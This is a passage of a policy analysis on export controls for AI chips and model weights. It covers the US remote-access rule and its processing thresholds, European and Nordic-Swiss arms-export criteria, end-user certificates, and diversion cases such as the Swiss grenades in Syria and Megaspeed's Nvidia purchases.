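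Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the tests. As a hypothetical example of how they work together, a data centre in northern Sweden buys 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 900 of them to the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company.

The licence requirement applies if the seller has "knowledge" at the time of the sale that the data centre will serve such a customer. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoided finding out. A seller who has read the rental contract clearly has knowledge, but one who sells through two distributors may not. For this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns and controls them.

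The test for a customer's nationality covers companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. It also covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, so an Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. This is a much better test than place of incorporation, since anyone can register a company in Dublin in a few days. But if a Chinese founder moves the parent company to Singapore, the group may fall outside the test, and officials would then have to decide whether the move was real.

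The third test is volume. The seller needs a licence when the access exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 900 of them total about 14.2 million and the seller needs a licence. If the Chinese-owned customer rented only 700, the total would be about 11.1 million and the seller would not need one under this test.

BIS anticipated two ways around this number. It adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which share resources and balance workloads as one system, so the operator cannot treat 500 chips in Sweden and 500 linked chips in Norway as separate. A later change of use also counts. If the customer starts with 700 chips and asks for 100 more the next year, the operator needs a licence before providing them, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

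Under the ordinary *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product is exempt from US control if American parts make up only a small share of its value, no more than 25 per cent for most destinations. The new rule has no such exemption when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use, so a server assembled in Taiwan remains under US control because of the chips inside it.

BIS reviews applications under this part case by case, without presuming refusal. Data centres that already served these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are exempt because BIS sees less danger in them. Because these systems run on the same chips as other workloads, a data centre that relies on the exemption will need a way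 to know what its tenant is computing.

A separate part of the rule covers where the chips go, regardless of who rents them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to carry a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions, monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Sweden, Switzerland and Norway are not among the five countries, but the data-centre test applies worldwide. A data centre in Norway could therefore need US permission to serve a Chinese tenant, even though Norwegian law would not regulate the arrangement unless the work directly served a foreign military.

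### How much computing the threshold allows

The number of chips under the threshold depends on the chip. The figures come from Nvidia's published speeds, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Published speed | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | About 36,000 | About 330 |
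| B300 | Up to 15,000 at 4 bits | About 60,000 | About 200 |

About 760 H100s fill 95 standard servers and draw roughly a megawatt before cooling, which is small for an AI data centre but still a useful amount of computing. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower connections between chips. That run would take about five months on 760 chips. A model like Grok 3, which needed more than a hundred times as many operations, would take over fifty years at the same efficiency.

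The rule should therefore keep a Chinese company from training the very largest models in one rented data centre, but it would still allow an efficient run like DeepSeek's without a licence. It may also allow a company to run finished models at many sites, because the sites don't need to be connected. For example, a customer might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and use them all to answer users' questions. It is uncertain whether BIS would call those sites linked, since the definition includes digital links but also requires the facilities to work as a unified whole.

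It is also unclear how to count several small customers. BIS's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in others. If a data centre has fifty Chinese tenants with twenty H100s each, it exceeds the threshold only if BIS counts their chips together. A cautious operator would assume that BIS does. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the aggregation method among the main points on which industry should comment before the 19 January 2027 deadline.

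### Objections and replies

Part of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it without prior notice and comment, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that before. SIA (2025), the American semiconductor association, had made a similar complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule, objecting that the government had not formally consulted the industry and had worked from inaccurate data.

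The reply on secrecy is fairly strong, because months of public notice would have let Chinese tenants sign long contracts and take delivery first. It is weaker on drafting, because the people who run BIS's licensing system know where a definition will cause trouble, and consultation usually catches problems like the uncertainty about small tenants.

Data centres that relied on the old opinions have a stronger complaint. Wiley concludes that US export controls did not bar them from renting chips to Chinese companies before November. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's assertions about the legal status of those earlier deployments "contestable". A business that followed the regulator's published advice should not have to worry that the regulator will later call its conduct unlawful. The 90-day period partly addresses this by giving operators a way to continue, although BIS could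 take most of that time to decide an application.

The rule has also had effects beyond its text. Stan (2026), citing CNBC, reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that sellers were refusing to supply companies that rent out AI chips if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms. Nvidia's earlier limit was half the capacity, and BIS's threshold permits about 760 H100s. Rental prices for the B300 had fallen by about seven per cent in a month, and thousands of the chips had come up for sale. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or cancelled (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

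This means that harmless customers lose access too, and that the carefully chosen threshold has little effect for now, though supporters of the rule may count it as a success because sellers are doing the government's work. Banks have also put loans for related projects on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues. Licensing officers in Europe know a milder version of the problem, in which a company drops a lawful customer because checking costs more than the sale is worth. A regulator can reduce it by answering questions and applications quickly.

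Other critics think the rule does too little. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, because the chips never leave the country and there is no export to license. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by letting the government control the access itself. The same analysts estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China, roughly 1,500 times the power of a cluster at the threshold. If the true figure is even half that, physical smuggling matters at least as much as the line between 700 and 800 rented chips.

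China has threatened countermeasures, and Nvidia has long argued that tighter controls push Chinese developers towards domestic chips. This is a drawback if Chinese chips are nearly as good and available in quantity. If they are scarce, Chinese companies lose computing power for as long as the shortage lasts, which is what the US government wants. According to the AIAIAI.FYI summary, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train at home and run their models abroad, which would fit a threshold that restricts large clusters more than scattered ones.

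Under the opinions of 2009 and 2014, a Chinese company that sends questions to a finished American model hosted in Virginia would normally not be receiving an export, and the November rule does not clearly change that for servers in the United States. But the government had taken the opposite view of model access in its June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models. For a server abroad, the preamble's phrase "direct or indirect access" to computing power might cover a hosted model if one customer used enough of it. A provider would struggle to tell how many chips one customer is using, though, when thousands of customers share each chip.

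## Judging the destination country

Once a transaction counts as an export, the licensing officer must judge the country that will receive the item. For military equipment, EU member states use eight criteria from Common Position 2008/944, a joint foreign-policy decision. Each state still decides its own cases and may be stricter. Norway, which is outside the EU, also applies these criteria, while Switzerland has its own. The current wording of the EU criteria is in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025).

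| Criterion | What the officer has to judge | If the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| One | Whether the export would break an embargo, treaty or other international commitment | Must refuse |
| Two | Whether there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war | Must refuse |
| Three | Whether it would provoke or prolong armed conflict inside the country | Must refuse |
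| Four | Whether there is a clear risk of aggression against another country | Must refuse |
| Five | The effect on the security of member states, friends and allies | Must weigh it |
| Six | The country's record on terrorism, alliances and international law | Must weigh it |
| Seven | The risk of diversion or unwanted re-export | Must weigh it |
| Eight | Whether the purchase would seriously hamper the country's development | Must weigh it |

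As written, Criterion Two sets a fairly low bar for refusing a licence. If there is a clear risk that a police force might use rifles against protesters, the licensing officer must refuse the export, even without evidence that it will. But the EU's Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction over foreign policy, so each government decides for itself what counts as a clear risk.

The 2025 revision added serious violence against women and children to Criterion Two and the circumvention of sanctions to Criterion Seven. It also qualified Criterion Three, which now applies "without prejudice to the legitimate and lawful security and defence" of the recipient. Under the old wording, an officer who read the criterion literally could have refused weapons for Ukraine, since arming an invaded country prolongs the war.

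Officers must also apply the criteria to listed dual-use items if there are serious grounds for believing that the user will be the armed forces, internal security forces or a similar body. If the EU listed model weights, officers would have to apply all eight criteria to a sale to a foreign police force, while for a sale to a foreign bank the criteria would be only one consideration among several.

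### National rules in Sweden, Norway and Switzerland

Sweden added the destination country's democratic status to its export guidelines in April 2018, a criterion the Swedish Government calls unique to its system. Under the guidelines, "the weaker the democratic status the less scope for granting a licence." Grave deficiencies in democracy, or serious and extensive human rights violations, are obstacles to a licence. The only "unconditional obstacle" is a breach of international law or of an international decision such as an embargo. Licensing officers weigh everything else in an overall assessment, and a strong defence interest can outweigh a poor democratic record.

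The guidelines also separate equipment for combat, such as missiles, from other military equipment, such as most radar. An officer should normally license the non-combat equipment if the recipient is at peace and has no grave problems with democracy or human rights. Spare parts and special ammunition for equipment that Sweden has already licensed should be approved unless there is an unconditional obstacle. A customer that has become more repressive since the original sale can therefore usually keep its Swedish weapons working.

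Sweden revised the guidelines again from 1 August 2026. Previously an export had to meet a need of Sweden's own armed forces or have another security policy reason. *Changes in the regulatory framework for military equipment and export control* (2026), by the Swedish law firm Vinge, explains that an ally's need for equipment or expertise can now justify a licence.

Norway's main principle dates from 1959, when its parliament declared that Norway would not allow sales of arms or ammunition to areas at war or under threat of war, or to countries in civil war. The foreign ministry's guidelines, first issued in 1992, apply this principle by sorting countries into groups. NATO members, Nordic states and other approved countries may buy category A products, mainly arms and ammunition. Some other countries may buy only category B products, which are other military equipment, and countries covered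 by the 1959 declaration may buy neither. Licensing officers also consider human rights and democratic conditions.

Swiss law has the most rigid rules. Under Article 22a of the War Materiel Act, SECO may not license an export if the destination country is involved in an armed conflict or systematically and seriously violates human rights. It must also refuse if there is a high risk that the recipient will use the item against civilians or pass it to an undesirable user. The article has narrow exceptions, such as for sporting guns. According to the EDA, the armed-conflict ban applies even if the item has nothing to do with the conflict, so a country fighting only on land could not buy naval guns. Parliament voted in December 2025 to allow some exceptions to this ban, but opponents forced a popular vote, scheduled for 29 November 2026.

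### Four recipients compared

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) led the coalition that intervened in Yemen's civil war in March 2015.

| Recipient | Sweden | Norway | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia during the Yemen war | Refused some exports, continued follow-on deliveries | Sold no arms or ammunition; halted new licences for other equipment in 2018 | Refused items likely to reach Yemen, allowed parts for air defence |
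| UAE during the Yemen war | Refused some exports, sold radar aircraft | Halted arms and ammunition from the start of 2018 | Applied the same test as for Saudi Arabia |
| Israel since October 2023 | Issued no new sales licences | Reported no exports in 2023 or 2024 | Allowed no war materiel for Israel's armed forces |
| Ukraine since February 2022 | Donated and sold weapons | Donated weapons, and allowed direct sales from 2024 | Refused |

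Norway acted on the UAE as a precaution, without evidence that anyone had used its ammunition in Yemen. The Norwegian Government's *Exports of defence-related products in 2024* records no sales of military equipment to Saudi Arabia or the UAE from 2021 to 2024. Qatar, which had left the coalition in 2017, was Norway's largest customer in 2022, at NOK 2.3 billion, ahead of the United States. Qatar is no more democratic than the UAE, so a Swedish officer would have found the same fault in both. Under a principle concerned with war, the two countries differed because Qatar's part in the Yemen campaign had ended.

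Switzerland already banned arms exports to states in conflict, at that time through an ordinance, and on a plain reading the ban would have covered Saudi Arabia. The Federal Council read it more narrowly. It considered the war in Yemen an internal conflict, which the coalition had joined at the invitation of Yemen's government, and it held that the ban on exports to countries with an internal conflict applied only when the fighting was on the buyer's own territory. In 2016 it therefore decided case by case, based on the risk that the item would end up in Yemen.

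Switzerland could not read the rule this way for Ukraine, which was fighting another state on its own soil. Neutrality law also requires that any limit on private arms exports to one side apply equally to the other, so Switzerland could not keep its ban on Russia and exempt Ukraine. A rule meant to keep Swiss weapons out of wars therefore blocked exports to a country that had been invaded, but not to the countries bombing Yemen. The Swiss rule was stricter in wording than Norway's principle, but it led to looser decisions on Saudi Arabia and stricter ones on Ukraine.

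Norway set its 1959 principle aside within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The government could act quickly because the principle was a political declaration, not a statute. Norway's reported exports to Ukraine were NOK 945 million in 2024, but this is an underestimate because donors often reported old equipment at its low book value.

Israel is a limited test of the criteria because all three states had avoided arming it long before the war in Gaza. Sweden has not licensed a sale to the Israeli armed forces or any other Israeli state body since the 1950s. Its 2025 deliveries to Israel, worth SEK 11.6 million, were components for private companies under older licences.

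### Swedish radar aircraft for the UAE

The clearest test of Sweden's democracy criterion is the sale of GlobalEye aircraft to the UAE. The GlobalEye is a business jet that the Swedish company Saab fits with long-range radar to track aircraft, ships and vehicles. The UAE ordered its first two in November 2015, while its forces were fighting in Yemen. It ordered its last two at the end of 2020, more than two years after the criterion took effect. Saab (2024) announced the fourth delivery in April 2024, and the fifth followed later that year. Together, those two aircraft were worth about SEK 6 billion.

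The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies that bans political parties, so it seems to have "grave deficiencies" in democratic status on any reasonable reading of the phrase.

The Government relies mainly on its general argument about sustaining the defence industry, and it lists airborne radar among the most important product areas for this purpose. It also stresses that the ISP is independent and judges each application as a whole. The industrial argument has some merit, because the Swedish armed forces ordered the GlobalEye themselves in 2022, after the UAE had paid for much of the early production. ISDP (2026), a Stockholm think tank, adds a diplomatic reason and describes the aircraft as the backbone of a relationship that now includes regular political consultations.

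The critics' case concerns Sudan as well as democracy. *Vapenexport till Förenade Arabemiraten*, a question to the government in the Riksdag, cites UN and human rights reports that the UAE has armed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese militia accused of massacres, in breach of a UN embargo. The UAE denies this. Another question, *Situationen i Sudan och Sveriges vapenexport*, notes that the UAE was the largest buyer of Swedish arms in 2024. In *Stopp för vapenexport till Förenade Arabemiraten och Saudiarabien*, the Left Party's leader, Dadgostar, called for an immediate halt to arms exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In *Strategisk exportkontroll 2025*, from June 2026, the Riksdag's foreign affairs committee advised against a similar proposal.

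The better objection to this sale is that Sweden should not strengthen a government that arms a militia. The risk of diversion is a weak objection, since the militia could hardly operate a radar jet. Strengthening such a government falls under Criterion Six, but an officer only has to weigh that criterion and the democracy criterion, so neither could stop the sale if the officer thought Sweden's defence interest was large enough.

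The refusal figures suggest that the criteria do constrain smaller decisions. They count both banned tenders and refused licences.

| Country | 2006–2010 | 2011–2015 | 2016–2020 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Türkiye | 0 | 3 | 23 | 1 |
| All countries | 17 | 79 | 96 | 24 |

The ISP turned down 15 exports to the UAE in the same decade that Saab won its GlobalEye orders. The later fall in refusals is hard to interpret, because companies may have stopped applying after the ISP told them informally what it would refuse.

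Türkiye shows more clearly how much the exporter's own interests matter. Sweden restricted arms sales there in 2019, after the Turkish incursion into Syria, and lifted the restrictions while negotiating with Ankara over joining NATO. The peace group Svenska Freds, quoted in Arab News' *Sweden arms exports rose 18 percent in 2023*, said Sweden had put membership above human rights. Turkish democracy had not improved in the meantime, but Sweden now needed Türkiye's vote. A defender of the decision could reply that the guidelines are meant to serve Swedish security, and that few things mattered more to that security in 2022 than NATO membership.

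The presumption in favour of follow-on deliveries also limits the effect of the criteria. In 2025 the ISP granted 64 licences for sales to 21 countries outside Sweden's traditional circle of partners, excluding Ukraine. Of these, 58 involved follow-on deliveries, including all seven for the UAE. By then the criteria mostly affected which countries could become customers and had much less effect on sales to existing ones.

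An AI licence should probably not copy this presumption. A spare part restores an aircraft to what the officer approved, but a new version of a model may have abilities the old one lacked. The presumption could still cover updates that only fix faults, but a more capable model would need a new judgement of the country.

### Partner countries

The Swedish Government says it has no list of approved countries and the ISP judges every application individually. It nevertheless sees no foreign policy obstacle to cooperation with the 39 established partner countries. These countries received about 80 per cent of Sweden's military exports in 2025, up from about 70 per cent in 2024, when the UAE aircraft raised the share going elsewhere. Sales to them still need licences, but the ISP does not inspect deliveries there, and most large exporters do not have to notify it of smaller tenders to many of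 these countries.

Sweden makes almost no individual licensing decisions on dual-use exports to partner countries, which are the other EU members and the nine countries covered by the EU general licence EU001, including Norway and Switzerland. An exporter notifies the ISP once, when it first uses EU001, and 31 did so in 2025. More than half of Sweden's goods exports go to the EU and just over a quarter to the EU001 countries. Nobody can check whether dual-use exports follow the same pattern, but if they do, over three quarters of them leave without an officer judging the destination.

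This frees officers to look at harder cases. In 2025 Sweden issued 188 dual-use licences for exports to China, more than for any other country, and refused nine applications, although it sells China no military equipment. A small office could not examine such applications properly if it also had to examine every machine tool going to Denmark.

The drawback of a partner list is that it reflects alliances and changes slowly. In 2022 the European Parliament declared that Hungary was no longer a full democracy. Under the Swedish guidelines there was still no foreign policy obstacle to exporting military equipment to Hungary, because it was an EU member, and it bought SEK 2.5 billion worth from Sweden in 2025.

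### The country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, applied the same idea to chips and model weights worldwide. It put 18 partner countries in a top group with few limits, and about two dozen arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, in a bottom group that could expect refusal. All other countries fell in between.

Switzerland, unlike Sweden and Norway, was in the middle group, with Poland, Israel, India and the UAE. Each country in that group could import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Small orders and purchases by companies with special authorisation did not count towards this limit. A government could double the limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.

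The limit was generous for Swiss science. It would have covered more than four machines like Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano, which has 10,752 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 performance. But it was tight for a company hoping to train a leading model in Switzerland, since the American company xAI already had about 100,000 H100s in a single cluster in Memphis.

The reasons for the grouping are hard to reconstruct, but the most likely are a country's place in the chip supply chain and its closeness to Washington on technology policy. Membership of the international supplier groups does not explain it, since Switzerland belongs to all of them and Taiwan, which was in the top group, belongs to none. Neutrality does not explain it either, because Ireland was in the top group and Austria was not. Swiss officials raised the matter with the US government, and Swiss business and research groups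 warned that the rule would deter investment.

The European Commission also objected, because the rule put ten EU members in the top group and left out the other 17. Chips move freely within the EU's single market, so the rule would have created a division between member states that EU law does not recognise.

Country tiers are quick to apply, and a buyer in a top-tier country knows in advance how it will be treated. But officials judged Switzerland once for all Swiss buyers, which gave a hospital in Basel the same standing as a shell company in Zug. Sweden's overall assessment is loose, but it is made for each export.

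### Misuse in friendly countries

The European criteria were written to predict what governments will do with weapons. They work reasonably well when a developer sells an AI system to a foreign army, because aggression, repression and alliances are the right things to ask about. They are little help in assessing the risk from a criminal who uses a model to attack hospital networks, or a small group that wants help with a pathogen.

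People who might use a model for an attack are often in countries that any list of partner countries would include. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had bought its chemicals and equipment through front companies in Japan. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory. If such people could do real damage with a model, a system that scrutinised only distant autocracies would miss some of those most able to cause harm. Partner countries also have the most paying customers.

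Parts of Criterion Seven adapt better than the rest. An officer must consider whether the recipient country can protect the technology and whether someone might reverse engineer it. For model weights, the officer would judge whether a buyer could keep a foreign intelligence service out of its servers, and whether it might use the model's answers to train a competitor. Both depend far more on the buyer than on its country. An officer could also ask whether the recipient state punishes computer crime and helps foreign police. If it does, the exporter has some chance of stopping misuse once it has begun, which is a better reason for lighter treatment than an alliance.

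### A human rights criterion for surveillance

Human rights criteria fit AI best when the customer is a state agency that monitors people, because a licensing officer can identify the agency, check its record and refuse. Under Criterion Two, evidence that a user has carried out repression with "that or similar technology" counts against the user, so an interior ministry that had used face recognition to round up protesters should fail on its next application.

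Sweden already makes decisions of this kind for dual-use items with military users. In 2025 it refused two exports to Thailand for border and area surveillance and one to Oman for area surveillance, but licensed another to Oman for border surveillance. Since 2015, following a dispute over exports of phone-tracking equipment, Switzerland has required SECO to refuse a licence for internet or mobile phone surveillance equipment if there is reason to believe that the recipient will use it for repression.

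These rules do not cover some products used for surveillance. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that the Swedish company Axis Communications had supplied cameras for police surveillance in the Chinese city of Guilin. The sale needed no licence because ordinary network cameras were not on the control list. The EU's catch-all for surveillance tools probably also would not cover a general AI model that an agency uses to sort through millions of intercepted messages, because the model was not specially designed for covert surveillance.

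Green members of the Swedish parliament proposed a total ban on exports of AI and surveillance technology to China and other authoritarian regimes. In June 2026 the foreign affairs committee advised rejecting the proposal. It argued that exporters must already report suspected misuse of surveillance tools, and that the European Commission had issued guidelines in October 2024 to help them. This argument holds for tools like phone-tracking equipment but not for general models, which are likely to provide most new surveillance ability. However, a total ban would also take translation and medical software away from people living under those regimes.

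A narrower rule would require a licence whenever a developer adapts or hosts a model under contract for a foreign police force, intelligence agency or interior ministry, whatever the model was designed for. There are few enough of these contracts for officers to read each one. Hosting would also allow some control after a licence was granted, because the provider could end the service if the agency's conduct changed. The rule would not cover an agency that downloads an open-weight model, or one that buys access through an ordinary company and conceals who is using it.

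## Checking the buyer and the real user

A licensing officer uses the country criteria to decide how to treat a buyer in Abu Dhabi, but must also find out whether that buyer will keep the item and use it as promised. The main evidence is usually an end-user certificate, a signed statement in which the recipient says who will use the item and for what. It is meant to prevent diversion, which occurs when an exported item goes to a user or use that the licence did not allow.

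### What the Swiss forms ask for

The exporter gets the certificate from its customer and sends it to the licensing office. One of the simplest Swiss versions is the template *End-user certificate (EUC) for non-licensable industrial goods* from Rieter, a textile machinery maker. The customer fills it in on its own letterhead, giving the supplier, the goods, their quantity and value, the intended use and the destination country. The customer must also describe any military use, or state that there is none. It gives the end user's full name and address and the place of use, which may not be the office that placed the order. It certifies that it will use the goods only for the stated purpose and not for nuclear or chemical weapons.

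For dual-use items the customer also promises not to pass the goods to a third country without SECO's consent. A copy of that certificate posted by CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, waives this requirement for re-exports to 29 countries, including Turkey and Ukraine. The end user or a government official signs it by hand and adds a name and job title in block letters.

Under Switzerland's *Federal Act of 13 December 1996 on War Material*, SECO may normally license war materiel deliveries only to a foreign government or a company acting for one. That government must sign a non-re-export declaration, a promise not to pass the item on without Switzerland's consent. SECO's *Forms and templates* requires the original document, printed on the end user's official letterhead, showing who signed it and in what capacity.

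For larger sales outside a list of 25 mostly Western countries, SECO may also ask for a diplomatic note, a formal message from the buyer's government. A note is harder to forge than a letter because the Swiss foreign ministry receives it from an embassy it already deals with. The buyer's government can also less easily claim later that one officer signed without authority.

Private buyers use separate forms. A foreign arms dealer signs a resale declaration, and the exporter must show that the destination country has issued an import permit or doesn't require one. The permit is useful because it comes from someone other than the buyer.

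An officer can test a certificate by asking the embassy in the buyer's capital to confirm that the signatory holds that job and signed the document, and can compare the quantity ordered with the buyer's size. In Sweden, an inquiry by the ISP discusses import permits and a "bona fide" test of the buyer alongside the certificate. BIS publishes warning signs for American exporters. Customers may be reluctant to say what a product is for, order something that doesn't fit their business, offer cash for an expensive item, or turn down installation and training that buyers normally want. The delivery address may belong to a freight company. An honest start-up could show several of these signs, so they are reasons to ask more questions but don't prove wrongdoing by themselves.

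### Genuine buyers who passed weapons on

Switzerland had a signed declaration for the hand grenades that later appeared in Syria. The Swiss manufacturer RUAG had sold them to the UAE's armed forces. According to SECO's *Federal Council acknowledges inquiries concerning Swiss hand grenades allegedly used in Syria*, the shipments came to 225,162 grenades, and the UAE armed forces signed the declaration at director level. The buyer and the signature were genuine, and the quantity was plausible, at four or five grenades for each of the roughly 50,000 members of the UAE's armed forces.

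In July 2012 Swiss newspapers reported that one of the grenades had reached the Syrian town of Marea. Switzerland suspended arms licences for the UAE, and the two governments investigated together. The Swiss Federal Council's *Swiss hand grenades in Syria* reports that the UAE had given part of the shipment to Jordan in 2004 to help it fight terrorism, and that the grenades evidently went from there to Syria. Checking the certificate in 2003 might not have caught this, because the UAE may have had no such plan when it signed.

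Switzerland lifted the suspension that September. Defaiya's *Switzerland Lifts Freeze on Weapon Exports to UAE* (2012) reported that new applications for the UAE had to include a declaration giving Switzerland the added right to carry out on-site inspections. The Federal Council also ordered changes to the rules on declarations. In its current wording, the Swiss government's *Ordinance of 25 February 1998 on War Material* (1998) commits the buyer's government not to "export, sell, lend, or gift" the items without consent. The mention of gifts matters because an officer who gives items to an ally for free may not think of it as a re-export.

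Sweden had a similar problem with Carl-Gustaf launchers sold to India. In December 2012 Swedish media published pictures of one in Myanmar, which was under an EU arms embargo. The ISP found that the weapons had come from India, and the trade minister, Ewa Björling, told parliament that Sweden had asked India for an explanation. AFP's *India probing presence of Swedish arms in Myanmar* (2012) reported that India was investigating and that an Indian minister denied supplying Myanmar. The Indian army was a credible end user by any normal test, so it would have passed a buyer check.

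It is hard to identify anything Sweden changed as a result. In April 2023 members of the Swedish parliament were still proposing a strategy to stop Swedish arms from reaching Myanmar, according to Justice For Myanmar's *Sweden must act to stop Indian arms sales to Myanmar military* (2023). By then the campaign group had found that an Indian company, Sandeep Metalcraft, was sending fuses for the Carl-Gustaf to Myanmar. Saab replied that it had no business with the company and would contact its Indian counterparts. Justice For Myanmar's *India supplying fuzes to Myanmar military, deepening complicity in its atrocity crimes* says that Saab did not answer when asked whether its Indian production agreements restrict exports to other countries. An end-user certificate for launchers shipped from Sweden does not cover what Indian factories make.

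Private companies in friendly countries are another weak point. According to The Swiss Times' *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company* (2024), a SECO report found that 645,000 rounds of Swiss sniper ammunition had allegedly gone to Ukraine through a Polish company in July 2023. Poland is on SECO's list of 25 low-risk countries. SECO responded by requiring a written declaration from private recipients too. Many Swiss people wanted to help Ukraine, but a buyer willing to break the terms for Ukraine could also break them for a worse customer.

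### Norwegian naval vessels in Nigeria

In the Norwegian case, the buyer lied. In 2012 the Norwegian Defence Logistics Organisation sold six surplus navy missile torpedo boats and a large surplus support vessel, the *Horten*, to the British company CAS-Global for about $12 million. As Tufts University's *CAS-Global Ltd. and the Private Nigerian Coast Guard Fleet* recounts, CAS-Global told Norwegian officials that it would own the boats and keep them under the British flag, and that they would mainly protect fisheries for ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. Instead, they went to a private Nigerian security company, Global West Vessel Specialist, which a former rebel leader known as Tompolo probably controlled. The Norwegian newspaper *Dagbladet* reported that the boats had been rearmed with 20-millimetre guns.

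The navy had removed the ships' weapons before the sale, so the ships did not count as defence exports. Only Norway's catch-all clause applied, as Corruption Tracker's *CAS-Global Ltd. and the Private Nigerian Coast Guard Fleet* also notes. The decision therefore depended on what officials knew about the buyer. The foreign ministry got its information about the *Horten* from the logistics organisation, which wanted to sell the ship. A court later convicted one of that organisation's officers, Bjørn Stavrum, for receiving about $242,000 from CAS-Global.

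Any one of several warning signs should have prompted someone to ask CAS-Global who was paying. Executives from Global West inspected the torpedo boats three months before the sale was final. The loan papers involved a Nigerian bank, and the refitting work suggested that Global West would operate the boats. British customs officers also alerted their Norwegian colleagues to press reports about the company's possibly corrupt links with a Nigerian government agency.

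The United Kingdom could also have stopped the *Horten*, which needed a British re-export licence. According to the campaign group Corruption Watch, whose findings Tufts University summarises, a junior official approved it after a superficial review. When doubts arose, senior officials demanded a high standard of proof before they would reverse the decision. Approval commonly shifts the burden of proof from the applicant, who had to show that the buyer was sound, to those who doubt it.

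A Norwegian parliamentary inquiry in 2016 criticised the logistics organisation's sales-first culture, its reclassification of the ships, and the weak requirement for end-user certificates. Norway's current regulations require a licence for military products whatever their condition, which should make it harder to take a warship off the list by removing its guns.

### What Nvidia asked Megaspeed

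Chip sales have the same conflict of interest, since the company that checks the buyer also profits from the sale. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation over access to American chips, was spun off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, says Megaspeed quickly bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Most came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions.

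When Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a customer, Megaspeed had no reported revenue, and its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told two congressional committees in December 2026 that the review "did not find any red flags". Thairath, a Thai newspaper, reported, citing Bloomberg's findings, that Megaspeed imported Nvidia equipment worth many thousands of times its cash.

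When a company buys far more than it can afford, someone else is paying, and that payer is probably the real user. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes internal records, reviewed by Reuters, that suggest the real user in Megaspeed's case was a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The subsidiary appears repeatedly as a customer, and two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for computing equipment.

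The records also list orders for 3,450 servers with Nvidia's H100 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 27,600 chips, roughly 36 times what the November 2026 rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Reuters could not establish which orders Megaspeed received or who used the equipment. Before that rule, renting chips to an Alibaba subsidiary was not normally an export, so the records alone don't show that anyone broke the law.

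The Megaspeed case also shows the limits of ownership tests. Checking where the company was registered would have pointed to Singapore. Tracing its parent would have led to the shell company, and behind that perhaps to an individual, to whom a headquarters test can't be applied. Checking Megaspeed's customers works better, because the Singapore subsidiary among them clearly belongs to Alibaba. But this depends on the data centre reporting its tenants truthfully.

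Front companies can defeat a check on the customer's name. In December 2026 US prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They allege that he used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and Chinese customers (*CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips*, 2026). If so, a supplier that refused every order from Megaspeed would still have filled these orders. Megaspeed has not been charged and has said that its business is lawful. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore charged three men in a separate case with misrepresenting the end user of servers.

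### Why a supplier may not ask

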